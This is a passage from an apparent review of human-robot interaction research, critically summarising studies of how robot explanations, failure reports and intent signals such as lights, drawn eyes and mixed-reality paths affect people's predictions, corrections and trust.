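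The researchers report that people in the first group finished the first order significantly faster than people without explanations (p = 0.044), but not significantly faster than the 9.3-second group (p = 0.120). However, the three groups did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.152). These figures are hard to reconcile, because with an overall p-value that high, every pair in the Tukey test they used should have a p-value above 0.1. The benefit could still be large, since the overall result is compatible with a gap of up to about one standard deviation between the first group and the group without explanations. The researchers excluded two people without explanations who got lost and never finished, which probably made that group look faster than it was.

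The groups showed no sign of a difference on the second order (p = 0.658), presumably because everyone had learned the recipe by then. They did differ significantly in how helpful they found the robot (p = 0.019) and how efficient they thought the teamwork was (p = 0.029), and the group with the estimate gave the highest ratings. The evidence that the estimate improved people's opinions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them faster. The study didn't test whether people could predict what the robot would do.

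The 9.3-second rule doesn't help a person who is busy with the wrong job, and it interrupts someone who is right to wait for the robot. The robots may also have given different numbers of explanations, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Much of what the robot said also told the person what to do, so a student could have finished sooner by following instructions, without learning anything about how the robot decides.

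A robot can use a person's gaze, as well as movement, to decide when to explain something. Bielefeld University's *Robot Nao as an attentive explainer* (2025) describes a model that lets a small humanoid robot decide whether and when to use negation in its explanations. Participants wore eye trackers while they solved 20 tasks, and the university reports fewer errors with adaptive explanations. Again, the robot was explaining the person's task rather than its own policy.

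### The cost of reading a decision tree

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) tested a fuller explanation that showed the robot's whole decision rule on screen. In the video game Minecraft, a person and a simulated robot worked together on a four-level house made of 89 pieces. The robot could gather materials and make tools and some parts, but only the person could build the house.

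The robot's policy was a decision tree. The researchers designed each tree by hand, with two levels of yes-or-no questions and four possible endings, and switched to a new one at each of five stages of the build. One of them might have looked like this invented example:

| Wood in the chest | Second question | Robot's action |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 pieces | Is the person chopping wood? Yes | Mines stone |
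| Less than 10 pieces | Is the person chopping wood? No | Chops wood |
| 10 pieces or more | Does the robot have a pickaxe? Yes | Mines stone |
| 10 pieces or more | Does the robot have a pickaxe? No | Makes a pickaxe |

A player who reads this tree can see that if they start chopping wood when the chest is low, the robot will go for stone. A status message such as "Chop Birch Wood" doesn't give them that information. The tree is also a faithful explanation, because the robot uses it to choose its actions. But it can double in size with every extra level, so a tree with five levels could have 32 endings.

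In the first experiment, 48 people watched the game without playing, for about 10 minutes each with no explanation, with the status message and with the tree. The video stopped every two minutes for questions. Both explanations improved people's knowledge of how the robot made decisions, and the tree improved it more. Only the tree significantly improved their answers to prediction questions, which covered the robot's next action and what would have to happen for it to do a particular job.

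The second experiment had 30 participants, all with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft. Each first built the house alone. Their times fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster players experts and the other 13 novices. Everyone then built the house with the robot three times, once with each type of explanation. They thought they were working with three different robots, but the program was always the same.

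Novices finished significantly faster with the status message than with the tree or no explanation, and they were not significantly faster with the tree than with no explanation. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without. Half of the players also saw a second display of how the robot inferred what they were doing, and experts who saw it were slower than experts who didn't.

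Paleja and colleagues suggest that the robot already behaved much as experts expected, so reading about it took them more time than it saved. This is plausible, but the evidence is fairly thin. The researchers divided the players into novices and experts after looking at their building times, and the result for experts only just reaches significance (t = 2.09, p = 0.04). Even the novices were experienced players, so the experiment provides little evidence about someone's first day with a robot.

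Taken together, experts and novices rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent, closer to them and a better teammate than the robot without an explanation, but the tree did not make either group faster. Ratings of mental workload did not differ significantly between explanations.

### The same rule as a tree, text or code

The tree gave Minecraft players more information than the status message, so those experiments can't separate the effect of format from that of content. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) kept the content the same by showing different people one three-level decision tree for a simulated self-driving car as a diagram, plain text, simplified text with indentation, or program code.

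The 231 online participants watched four eight-second clips of the car on a motorway and predicted what it would do next. They then predicted again for the same clips with an explanation in view. According to the published estimates, people with the diagram got about 1.1 more of the four clips right than people with plain text, and 1.3 more than people with simplified text.

People rated the simplified text as more useful than the diagram, although the diagram improved their predictions and the simplified text did not. They rated the code as harder to use than any other format. The format had no significant effect on trust.

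The diagram's advantage over simplified text for prediction was smaller among people with little computer science experience. Only 46 participants reported any such experience, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Starting the study with a video of the car crashing made people's attitudes to the car worse but did not significantly affect their predictions.

Both studies found that when people have nothing else to do, a decision tree helps them predict what a robot will do. The motorway study didn't include a shared task, so it can't show whether the tree would also slow people down. Together, the studies suggest that a practical compromise is to teach people the tree before work starts and show only a short status message during it, but neither study tested that combination.

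### When the partners depend on each other

*The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2022) tested whether explanations matter more when teammates depend on each other. Seventy-two people worked with a simulated rescue robot on two ten-minute missions, each with eight victims to collect in a set order. In one mission, the person and the robot had four victims each and separate places to deliver them. In the other, they shared all eight. The robot could not carry critically injured adults or tell an injured boy from an injured girl, so it had to ask for help.

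Four versions of the robot each worked with 18 people. The silent version only asked for help. The second also reported what it was doing, and the third added why. The fourth, adaptive version gave each reason only once, and in the last five minutes it sent only the most important messages.

The researchers paused each mission twice to ask eight questions about the robot, most of them with five possible answers. Participants also rated their workload from 0 to 100.

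| | Silent | What | What and why | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, separate work | 18% | 42% | 47% | 44% |
| Correct answers, shared work | 56% | 59% | 71% | 69% |
| Workload, separate work | 39 | 35 | 30 | 34 |
| Workload, shared work | 45 | 39 | 37 | 37 |

When the work was separate, people with the silent robot did no better than guessing, and all three versions that communicated helped significantly. When the work was shared, even people with the silent robot knew a good deal about the robot, perhaps because they had to watch it more closely. Only people whose robot always gave reasons did significantly better than those with the silent one. But people with the adaptive version scored just two percentage points lower, so this doesn't show that a robot has to keep repeating its reasons.

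The two rows of correct answers are hard to compare because some questions differed between the missions. In the shared mission, for example, one question was about which victims the robot could not carry, and the silent robot revealed this whenever it asked for help. Most questions in both missions were about what the robot had done or was doing, and only one, in the separate mission, was about its next action. The gain was therefore mainly in people's awareness of the robot rather than their ability to predict what it would do.

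The communication style had no significant effect on workload or on team performance, a score that combined time left, victims rescued and whether they were rescued in the right order. All three talkative versions raised trust and self-rated understanding, but adding reasons did not significantly raise either further.

Hearing the robot's reasons may have helped people divide the work with it. People left the robot to collect more of the victims they had found when it gave reasons, constantly or adaptively, than when it was silent. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that people were more willing to let the robot finish the job when they knew why it was heading for an area.

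People who answered more questions correctly also tended to be on better-performing teams. Scoring 10 percentage points higher on the questions was associated with about 1 extra point of team performance when the work was separate and 2.7 when it was shared. This is only a correlation, and good players may notice more. The larger difference for shared work fits the idea that knowledge of a robot is more useful when its actions determine what the person can do next.

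### Learning the task and reading the explanation

People get better at a task while they work with a robot, so how much an explanation helps them and the effort it takes to follow can change. *The Effect of Explanations from a Robot Teammate on Humans* (Packy, 2025), a University of Maryland dissertation, examined this in three studies. People learned a task with a fixed sequence of steps, and judged computer-generated explanations of varying correctness before and after learning it. In the second and third studies, they worked with a humanoid robot, and Packy recorded their brain activity, performance, trust and self-rated workload.

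Packy concludes that learning gave people an internal model of the sequence, so judging the quality of an explanation took them less mental effort. This is compatible with the Minecraft results, where explanations slowed experts down, because an explanation can be easy for an expert to check and still not be worth checking. Performance improved because people learned the task, so the improvement isn't evidence that the explanations made anyone faster or better at predicting the robot.

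Detailed help can also slow people down at first but improve their performance overall. Neuroscience News' *Detailed Robot Feedback Can Overload Human Learners* reports on 90 adults who had to work out where to put objects from a humanoid robot's instructions in Swahili, a language they didn't know. Detailed, personalised feedback after a mistake slowed their recovery on the next attempt but led to better performance overall. Although the feedback was about the learner's mistakes rather than the robot's policy, the result suggests that a single timed round can underestimate how much an explanation helps. Looking only at the first order in the cooking game can overestimate the benefit, because people may no longer need the explanation by the second order.

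## Explaining failures so that people can correct the robot

The robots in these joint tasks could usually do their share of the work, but when a robot fails, its explanation also has to help its teammate fix the problem. In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) had 55 people work with a physical robot to fill a shelf, and the robot failed 11 times by design.

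### Three failures and three levels of detail

The Baxter robot picked household objects off a table, carried them to the shelf and placed them. Each person worked through four rounds of four objects, and none had worked physically with a robot before. The planned failures were of three types:

- **Pick:** the object didn't fit the gripper, so the person had to put it there.
- **Carry:** the object was too heavy, so the robot handed it to the person to shelve.
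- **Place:** the destination was out of reach, so the robot again handed the object over.

The robot always shook its head and acted out the problem with its arm. It could then add words at one of three levels. For a place failure, they were:

| Level | What the robot says about the failure | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Low: failed action | "I can't place the object" | "Place it for me" |
| Medium: failed action and cause | Adds that the destination is out of its arm's reach | Asks the person to place the object |
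| High: last success, failed action and cause | Also adds that it can carry the object | Asks the person to place it "on the shelf location that is out of my reach" |

Three groups of 11 people heard the same level of explanation in every round. Two more groups of 11 started with the high level and heard less in later rounds. One of these groups moved to medium, then low, then no words, while the other went straight to low and stayed there.

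### Why the best level depended on the failure

In the first round, everyone who heard the low-level or high-level explanation resolved the pick failure. A person can see that a box is too wide for a gripper, so "Hand it to me" is enough for them to know what to do.

For place failures, 2 of the 11 people who heard the low-level explanation resolved the failure, compared with 20 of the 33 who heard the high-level one (p = 0.034). Khanna and colleagues think that people understood that the robot couldn't place the object but put it on the upper shelf instead of the lower one. Neither the robot's movements nor the request "Place it for me" indicates which shelf to use.

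The results for carry failures are odder, because people who heard the medium level did worst. Their success rate was 55%, compared with 82% for the low level and 97% for the high level, and they were also the slowest. Khanna and colleagues suggest that extra information can get in the way if it doesn't point to a cause or a remedy, but the medium level did include the cause, the object's weight. The gap between low and medium is only three people, so it could easily be due to chance, and everyone in the medium group resolved the carry failures in later rounds.

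The high level included a more specific request than the others, as well as a different account of the failure. Someone told to use the shelf that the robot can't reach has little need to know that the robot managed to carry the object. The experiment can't show whether the history, the cause or the request made the difference, but for place failures the request seems most likely.

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) had introduced these levels in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, which reports an online experiment where 70 people watched a simulated robot fail in a kitchen. Participants had to name the cause of each failure and choose a fix, and the researchers scored the two answers separately. Explanations that gave the cause made people better at naming it than explanations that gave only the failed action (p = 0.014). For choosing the fix, Das and colleagues report that explanations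 giving the cause had a significant advantage only over no explanation. Naming the cause is also an easy test when the robot has just stated it.

People's preferences may not show that different failures need different explanations. In the shelf experiment, satisfaction in the first round did not differ significantly between levels. *RFM-HRI* (2026), a dataset of people's reactions to a medical robot that failed to retrieve items, found that 63.9% of users preferred the robot to be open about the failure in words, and that preferences did not vary significantly with the type of failure (p = 0.76).

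### Saying less each time

A robot that gives the full explanation every time wastes time once people have learned it. The place failures in the last two rounds test whether people still succeed when they hear less:

| Explanations over the four rounds | Resolved in round 3 | Resolved in round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Low throughout | 2 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Medium throughout | 5 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| High throughout | 8 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
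| High, medium, low, none | 2 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| High, low, low, low | 4 of 11 | 7 of 11 |

Khanna and colleagues conclude that people whose explanations shrank did about as well in the end as people who always heard the high level of explanation. This is reasonable for pick and carry failures, which nearly everyone could resolve by the last round, but doubtful for place failures. In round 3, the group on the slow reduction did much worse on place failures than the group that always heard the high level, and Fisher's exact test comparing only those two groups gives p = 0.03. Groups of 11 are also too small for a non-significant difference to show that two methods are equally good.

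The researchers say that the slow-reduction group's performance dropped when the verbal explanations stopped, but its success rate on place failures rose. The table suggests a simpler policy than a fixed schedule, in which the robot keeps giving the full explanation for each type of failure until the person has resolved it.

In a follow-up, *Adapting Robot's Explanation for Failures Based on Observed Human Behavior*, Naoum, Khanna and colleagues (2025) tried to judge each person's readiness from their behaviour instead. They used recordings of the same 55 people to predict confusion from their faces, gaze and gestures. The labels for who was confused also came from software that scores facial expressions. Accurate predictions would therefore show that the system can anticipate a puzzled expression, but not that it can anticipate when someone will use the wrong shelf.

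### Warning before the failure

A robot that checks its situation as it works can sometimes explain a problem before it fails. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) compared such a robot with one that explained its failures afterwards. In the online study, 186 people watched three videos of a physical robot trying to put a screw into a caddy, a tray for gearbox parts.

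The proactive robot had assumption checkers, extra steps in its behaviour tree that monitored whether the conditions for success still held. If a condition no longer held, the robot named the problem and said what it wouldn't be able to do. The reactive robot had no checkers, so it could report only which step had failed. A third version said only that it couldn't complete its task. After each video, participants chose the cause of the failure from a list.

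| True cause | Correct with no reason given | Correct with reactive explanation | Correct with proactive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screw bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone moved the screw bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The caddy was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

The proactive explanation was significantly better than both alternatives for all three failures. But it differed from the reactive explanation in content as well as timing, because it stated the underlying cause. When the bin was empty, the reactive robot said it could not pick up a screw because it could not detect one. After hearing this, 52% of people thought there were screws in the bin that the robot had failed to detect, compared with 5% of those who heard no reason. A co-worker who believed that might adjust the lighting instead of refilling the bin.

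Even people's ratings of the robots' timing partly reflect what the robots said. The reactive robot and the one that gave no reason spoke at the same point, but people rated the reactive robot's timing as more appropriate (4.35 versus 3.76 out of 7). To isolate the value of a warning, researchers would have to give one group a sentence before the failure and another group the same sentence after it. They would also have to let people act on it, since an early warning is mainly useful if there is time to move the caddy.

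### Finding what the reward function leaves out

All of these robots detected that something had gone wrong. A robot can also finish a task badly without detecting a failure, because its reward function leaves out something people care about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a way for a robot to find such gaps and ask for help.

Their robot infers its reward function from people's demonstrations, much as people inferred the delivery robot's. Suppose someone guides the robot's arm through three demonstrations of carrying a cup across a table. They keep the cup well away from a laptop but pay no attention to the cup's height, although they would prefer it low. The robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations, because people tend to be consistent about what they are attending to. The values in this example are invented.

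| | Distance from laptop | Height above table |
|---|---|---|
| Three demonstrations | 29, 30 and 31 cm | 10, 25 and 40 cm |
| Variance | 1 | 225 |
| Typical variance when people attend to it | 4 | 25 |
| Typical variance when they don't | 100 | 200 |
| Probability that the person neglected it | 5% | 99.7% |

The typical values are necessary because some features naturally vary more than others. Merker and colleagues obtain them from simulated demonstrators who attend to some features and ignore the rest. They found that the variances roughly follow a chi-squared distribution, which for three demonstrations gives a simple formula:

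likelihood of variance v = (1/m) × e^(−v/m)

Here m is the typical variance. The likelihood for height is (1/25) × e^(−9), or 0.000005, if the person was attending to it and (1/200) × e^(−1.125), or 0.0016, if they weren't. The second is more than 300 times as large, so if both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the robot can infer that the person almost certainly neglected height.

The robot still can't tell whether the person overlooked height or doesn't care about it. In a simulated version of the task, a language model first removed features that most people would consider irrelevant, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then names the most likely gap, says it is uncertain how to handle it, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. It can name only features on its list, so it will never ask about speed if speed isn't listed.

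### Watching the cup and hearing about it

Now suppose the robot carries the cup at 40 centimetres because height has a weight of zero in its reward function. A route at 10 centimetres would earn the same reward.

Someone watching the robot can see how much too high the cup is. But they might conclude that the robot is lifting it over the laptop. They would then demonstrate a wide route around the laptop, and might not lower the cup. They may also expect the robot to carry every cup at 40 centimetres, although its policy doesn't favour that height.

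Someone who hears "I am uncertain how to handle height" knows what to demonstrate, though they have to know the right height themselves. They can't predict whether the robot's next attempt will be too high or too low, so the explanation helps with correction more than with prediction. A fuller version, such as "I ignore height, so I may carry the cup at any height," would help with both.

### Corrections to a physical arm

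Merker and colleagues tested the request on 12 people who guided a physical Franka arm by hand as it carried a mug. They told everyone that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. Each person worked under three conditions, in varying order:

- **Unguided:** the robot simply asked for demonstrations.
- **Rollout:** it first carried the mug as it thought best, then asked.
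- **Explanation:** it named the feature it was uncertain about, then asked.

The neglected feature was distance from a person in one task and from a laptop in the other. Participants gave three demonstrations per task. The researchers trained a new reward function on these and a fixed set of earlier demonstrations, then checked how well the routes it scored highest met the four goals.

| | Unguided | Rollout | Explanation |
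|---|---|---|---|
| Change in quality of routes (0–1 scale) | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload score | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| People who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Only the explanation led to better routes, and its advantage over both alternatives was small but statistically significant (p < 0.001). Workload did not differ significantly, presumably because people pushed the same arm along similar routes each time. People who preferred the rollout liked having a concrete movement to correct, but they often focused on the wrong feature after watching one.

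The improvement depended on how the robot used the demonstrations. People who concentrated on the named feature became less consistent about the others. In the cup example, someone thinking about height might move the cup past the laptop at a distance of 15 centimetres in one demonstration and 50 in the next. If the robot treated those distances as deliberate, it would unlearn what it had already learned about laptops. After an explanation, the robot therefore used the new demonstrations to learn about the named feature and relied on the earlier ones for the other features.

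Without this weighting, the explanation condition scored −0.017, about the same as the other two. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The study is therefore weak evidence that explanations improve people's demonstrations themselves, but stronger evidence that a robot learns more from a demonstration when it has information about what the person was concentrating on. Naming a feature provides grounds for assuming that the person concentrated on it.

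When the robot named the person and the laptop, the average distances from them barely changed, but the distances varied much more. Merker and colleagues attribute this to the request being ambiguous. Some people showed the robot a safe working distance from the laptop, while others kept the mug as far away as possible. The robot might avoid this by stating in its request which way it tends to err.

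The robot's explanation always named the right feature because the researchers, not the detection method, chose it. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the request, but a request about the wrong feature could harm the robot's learning. If the robot asked about the laptop when the neglected feature was height, the person would attend to the laptop and the robot would discount whatever they showed it about height. In simulation, the method did almost as well as if it had known the right feature. However, the simulated demonstrators ignored neglected features completely, which is probably easier to detect than a real person's partial neglect.

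### Stepping in before the mistake

In the experiments described so far, the robot either stopped or asked for help, so nobody had to decide when to intervene. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the scouting robot, studied that decision in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Sixty people supervised a physical arm as it placed coloured shapes in matching holes. They could push the arm towards the right hole whenever they liked, so each push was in effect a prediction that the robot would otherwise fail.

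The robot was heading for the right hole in 75% of its 64 attempts for half of the participants and in 25% for the rest. Its movements were direct, legible or deliberately misleading.

| | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that needed correction | 16 | 48 |
| Share of those that people missed | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Share of good attempts that people corrected | 9.8% | 2.0% |
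| Average number of wrong decisions | 5.2 | 5.7 |

The last row, calculated from the others, shows that people misjudged the two robots about equally often but in different ways. They interfered with the competent robot too readily and let the incompetent one make more mistakes. Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. People missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, so tiredness seems a less likely explanation, even though the incompetent robot needed three times as many corrections.

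Legible motion did not significantly improve people's decisions. With only 10 people for each combination of competence and motion, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. People also tended to wait. With direct or legible motion, they stepped in with an average of only 4% to 16% of the route left, when the goal would have been fairly obvious anyway. Legible motion might help more when people need to correct the robot early, such as when its arm is moving towards someone's hand.

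Whether people need to predict a robot better in order to correct it better therefore depends on who notices the fault. If the robot detects it, as the shelf-filling robot did, a person needs only a pointer to the right shelf to fix it, and may learn nothing about the policy. If the robot doesn't detect it, the person has to predict the mistake, or at least recognise it afterwards, and then work out what to change.

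The person also needs a way to correct the robot. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) points out that a robot can explain a mistaken belief without letting the person correct it, and that few systems let people start the correction themselves. A worker could therefore predict the robot's next mistake and still be unable to prevent it.

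## Showing the next movement with lights, text, eyes or projected paths

The people who supervised the shape-sorting arm usually waited until it had almost reached a hole before they pushed it. A robot that signals its next movement could give them more time. It might use a light, a spoken phrase, a pair of drawn eyes or a picture of its planned path, and the person wouldn't have to know how it chooses its movements.

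### A walking robot that announces its turns

For *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, presented at a conference in March 2026, researchers made 78 videos, each about ten seconds long, of Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. The videos covered four scenarios: a crosswalk, a turn, passing a pedestrian and starting to move. Each of the 210 online participants watched ten videos and predicted what Spot would do next, choosing from turn left, turn right, go straight ahead, let the pedestrian go first, stop or "other".

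| Signal | Example | Correct predictions | Confidence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14% | 4.7 |
| Body movement | Leans left | 44% | 4.2 |
| Lights | Left light comes on | 58% | Not significantly different from no signal |
| Speech | "Turning left" | 82% | Above 5.5 |
| Text | "Turning left" on a display | 88% | Above 5.5 |

People who saw no signal were fairly confident but did no better than guessing, which would be right about 17% of the time with six possible answers. Body movement tripled accuracy but made people slightly less confident. Their confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether they needed a signal.

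The scores for text and speech are high partly because the signal almost repeats one of the answers. Someone who reads "turning left" only has to find "turn left" on the list. The researchers also enlarged the display in every video, and they acknowledge that people might do worse with such signals in person. Some phrases were less direct. "Pedestrian crossing", for example, fits both "let the pedestrian go first" and "stop", which may explain some of the remaining errors. The score for body movement may be too low, because the researchers had not optimised Spot's movements to be legible.

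Average trust was about 4.5 out of 7 without a signal and just above 5 with text or speech, but the differences were not statistically significant. Combining matching signals, such as a lean to the left and a left light, raised confidence to as much as 6.1, but people were no more accurate than with the light, speech or text alone.

### When two signals conflict

In some videos, Spot leaned left while its display indicated a right turn. Viewers were less confident than when the signals matched, especially when the body movement conflicted with a light, phrase or text, but no less confident than when there was no signal. Trust fell only slightly. The researchers had expected conflicting signals to have a larger negative effect.

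The paper doesn't report whether people believed the text or the body movement, and an accuracy score can't show this without a breakdown of the answers. Suppose the text indicates a right turn and the body a left turn, and 60% of viewers answer "turn right", 25% answer "turn left" and the rest choose something else. If Spot then turns right, 60% are correct, but a designer needs to know that most people believed the text over the body. People did twice as well with text alone as with body movement alone, so they would probably favour the text, but that is a guess.

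The small effect on confidence could be a problem. If two equally reliable signals contradict each other, a person who believes either one can expect to be right at most half the time. A co-worker who still feels as sure as usual may not stop to check.

### Eyes and arrows on a factory arm

The Spot videos stopped before the movement, and viewers had nothing else to do. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* (2025), Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch tested signals on people who sat opposite a physical robot and had a second task. The robot was Sawyer, an industrial arm with a built-in screen. On each of 38 trials, the arm moved towards one of six coloured squares on a table, and participants had to choose the same colour on a tablet as quickly as they could. They spent the rest of the 11-second trial on a memory task with geometric shapes,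 so a faster prediction left more time for it.

Fourteen people saw simple drawn eyes on the screen, 14 saw arrows and 14 saw a blank screen. The eyes or arrows began pointing to the target one second before the arm moved. The researchers didn't tell participants what the cues meant, because they expected people to follow them automatically.

Of the 28 people who had cues, 20 said they never or only sometimes used them. The cues did not significantly affect how quickly or accurately people made predictions, how well they did on the memory task, or their trust. People who were shown the eyes looked at the correct square earlier but didn't choose it significantly sooner. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch suggest that they waited for the arm to confirm the target, partly because some had trouble telling whether the eyes pointed to the front or back row. Eye tracking also showed that some people were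 still looking at the tablet when the cue first moved to the target.

Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2026) ran the experiment twice more with cues that were harder to miss, again with 42 people each time, in *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*. They explained and demonstrated the cues, exaggerated the difference between the cues for near and far squares, and kept the eyes or arrows fixed on the target while the arm reached for it.

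| Average | Eyes | Arrows | Blank screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2025 experiment** | | | |
| First look at the correct square | 2.87 s | 3.01 s | 3.30 s |
| Correct choice (last round) | 3.92 s | 3.95 s | 4.18 s |
| **First 2026 experiment** | | | |
| First look at the correct square | 2.51 s | 2.93 s | 3.27 s |
| Correct choice | 3.71 s | 4.08 s | 4.36 s |
| Share of choices correct | 88% | 95% | 95% |
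| **Second 2026 experiment** | | | |
| First look at the correct square | 2.48 s | 2.59 s | 3.04 s |
| Correct choice | 3.58 s | 3.80 s | 4.15 s |
| Share of choices correct | 95% | 95% | 94% |

This time, people did make faster predictions when they saw the eyes. In the six trials before the first wrong cue, they were 0.9 seconds faster than people with a blank screen in one experiment and 0.7 seconds faster in the other. Arrows produced no significant gain in speed in either experiment, although the pooled results showed a small one. People who saw the eyes made more wrong choices in the first experiment but not in the second, so there is little sign that they consistently gave up accuracy for speed.

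Saving time did not significantly improve scores on the memory task in either experiment. The researchers changed four things at once, so the results can't show whether the explanation, the demonstration or the clearer design made the cues useful. Even so, people may need a short lesson to understand a cue that looks self-explanatory to its designer.

### After the cue is wrong

In the middle of the second round, the eyes or arrows pointed to the wrong square twice in a row, for example to the cyan square while the arm moved to the yellow one. In the 2025 experiment, only 9 of the 28 people with cues noticed. Their trust had already fallen after the first round, when every cue was correct, possibly because the arm took a curved path. One participant thought the arm was "faking" a movement towards other squares.

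In the 2026 experiments, 47 of the 56 people with cues noticed the errors. Over the next six trials they chose more slowly, and those with the eyes were no longer significantly faster than people with a blank screen. Each look at the arm also lasted longer, which suggests they were checking the cue against the arm's movement. Some of the advantage returned in the final round, when every cue was correct again.

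Trust followed a similar course. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 5 in the first and second 2026 experiments.

| | After round 1 (all cues correct) | After round 2 (two wrong cues) | After round 3 (all cues correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 3.75 / 3.82 | 2.36 / 2.54 | 3.39 / 3.36 |
| Arrows | 4.14 / 3.96 | 3.18 / 3.14 | 3.93 / 3.93 |
| Blank screen | 3.75 / 3.64 | 3.89 / 3.79 | 3.96 / 3.64 |

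Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch conclude that trust recovered, because ratings after the third round did not differ significantly from those after the first. That conclusion is reasonable for arrows, but with the eyes, trust was still about 0.4 points lower in both experiments, and a group of 14 is too small to rule out a lasting loss.

People arguably showed better judgement by slowing down, since two wrong cues had given them good reason to wait for the arm. The analysis compares the trials before and after the errors, so it doesn't show how many people chose the wrong square when the cue was wrong. That figure would matter most in a shared workspace, because someone who trusted the cue might already have a hand on the yellow square.

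### Paths drawn in the workspace

Eyes and arrows show where an arm will end up, but not the path it will take. A mixed-reality headset can draw the whole path over the wearer's view of the room. *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2017) reports an early test of this with 32 people and a physical Baxter robot. Participants judged whether each of 14 arm movements would hit blocks on a table.

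Each participant predicted collisions in three ways. They first watched the arm move and pressed a stop button if they expected a collision. Then, while the arm stayed still, they judged planned movements using a headset that showed a trail of blue virtual arms over the real table, and using a similar picture on a monitor. The order of the headset and monitor varied.

| | Headset | Monitor | Watching the arm |
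|---|---|---|---|
| Movements judged correctly | 76% | 66% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 1.79 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Average time per movement | 12.0 s | 19.4 s | Not comparable |
| "I could accurately predict collisions" (1–7) | 5.28 | 3.38 | 4.06 |

Sensitivity corrects for people who answer "collision" whenever they are in doubt, and guessing would score zero. The headset was significantly better than the monitor on every measure in the table, but the monitor was not significantly better than watching the arm. Comparisons with watching the arm are less fair, because that condition always came first and people had to decide while the arm was moving. The preprint gives the time saved by the headset as 62%, which is roughly the share of time that remained. The journal version, *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays* (2019), gives the correct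 figure of 38%.

Even when people could see the complete path and take as long as they wanted, they misjudged about one movement in four. Some of these errors may be due to the hardware of the time. The headset had a narrow field of view, it couldn't hide virtual arms behind real blocks, and the picture sometimes drifted out of line with the robot. Newer headsets may reduce the errors, but these results don't show by how much.

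A flying robot needs such a display more than a robot that has a face or arms to gesture with. Szafir (2019), in *Mediating Human-Robot Interactions with Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality*, adds that flying robots are too noisy for sound signals to be practical. *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality* (Walker, Hedayati, Szafir and others, 2018) tested several headset designs with people who worked while a drone flew near them. In the baseline condition, people could tell where the drone was going only from the way it was facing.

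According to Wei's seminar slides on the study (2019), 60 people took part in five conditions, and three designs made their work more efficient than the baseline. IEEE Spectrum's *AR Makes Robots Better Co-Workers* reports that NavPoints, which marked the drone's planned route, worked best and was the design participants liked most. The simpler Arrow design gave less detail. The third, Gaze, turned the drone into a large eye. Like Sawyer's eyes, it could be effective without being reassuring. One participant had a good idea of where the drone was going but said that "giant floating eyeballs bring killer robots to mind".

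The drone experiment measured how well people did their own work, which is closer to what an employer wants to know than a prediction score. Later researchers have also tried cheaper equipment. NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* describes a smartphone system that shows a robot's goal, route and safety zones. But having to hold the phone is a drawback for an assembler who needs both hands.

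People may also enter a robot's space even when they can see it marked. In an experiment in *Spatially-Grounded Communication for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams* (Luebbers, 2024), people doing a shared block-building task did not always keep out of areas that a headset marked as the robot's.

### What people learn from a signal

A signal shows people what the robot will do next in its current situation, whereas a policy explanation should help them predict what it will do in situations they haven't seen.

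Suppose the assembly arm shows a green light a second before it holds out a part and an amber light before it waits. An assembler can work with these lights all morning without learning what determines whether the arm holds out a part or waits. When the tray is empty for the first time, an assembler who knows only the lights has to wait for a light to come on, while someone who knows the rule "I hold out the next part if your hands are free and there is one in the tray" can predict that the arm won't hold anything out.

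The assembler could try to work out the rule by remembering what was happening each time a light came on. But they could learn almost the same thing by watching the arm, since the lights only show each movement one second before the arm makes it.

The results are evidence that people can read a robot's signal, but they don't show whether people understand the policy behind it. Researchers could test this by switching the signal off, presenting new situations and comparing people who had used the signal with people who had only watched the robot. None of these experiments did so. With Sawyer, there was no rule to learn because the researchers had put the targets in a random order.

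Signals might make it harder to learn about a robot. In the second 2026 experiment, before the wrong cues began, people shown the eyes looked at Sawyer's arm significantly less often than those shown a blank screen. They would have had fewer chances to notice clues to the arm's next target if its movements had contained any. Similarly, in the scouting experiments, people who saw the robot's confidence made better decisions but were worse at naming its faulty parts.

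### Whether the next second is enough

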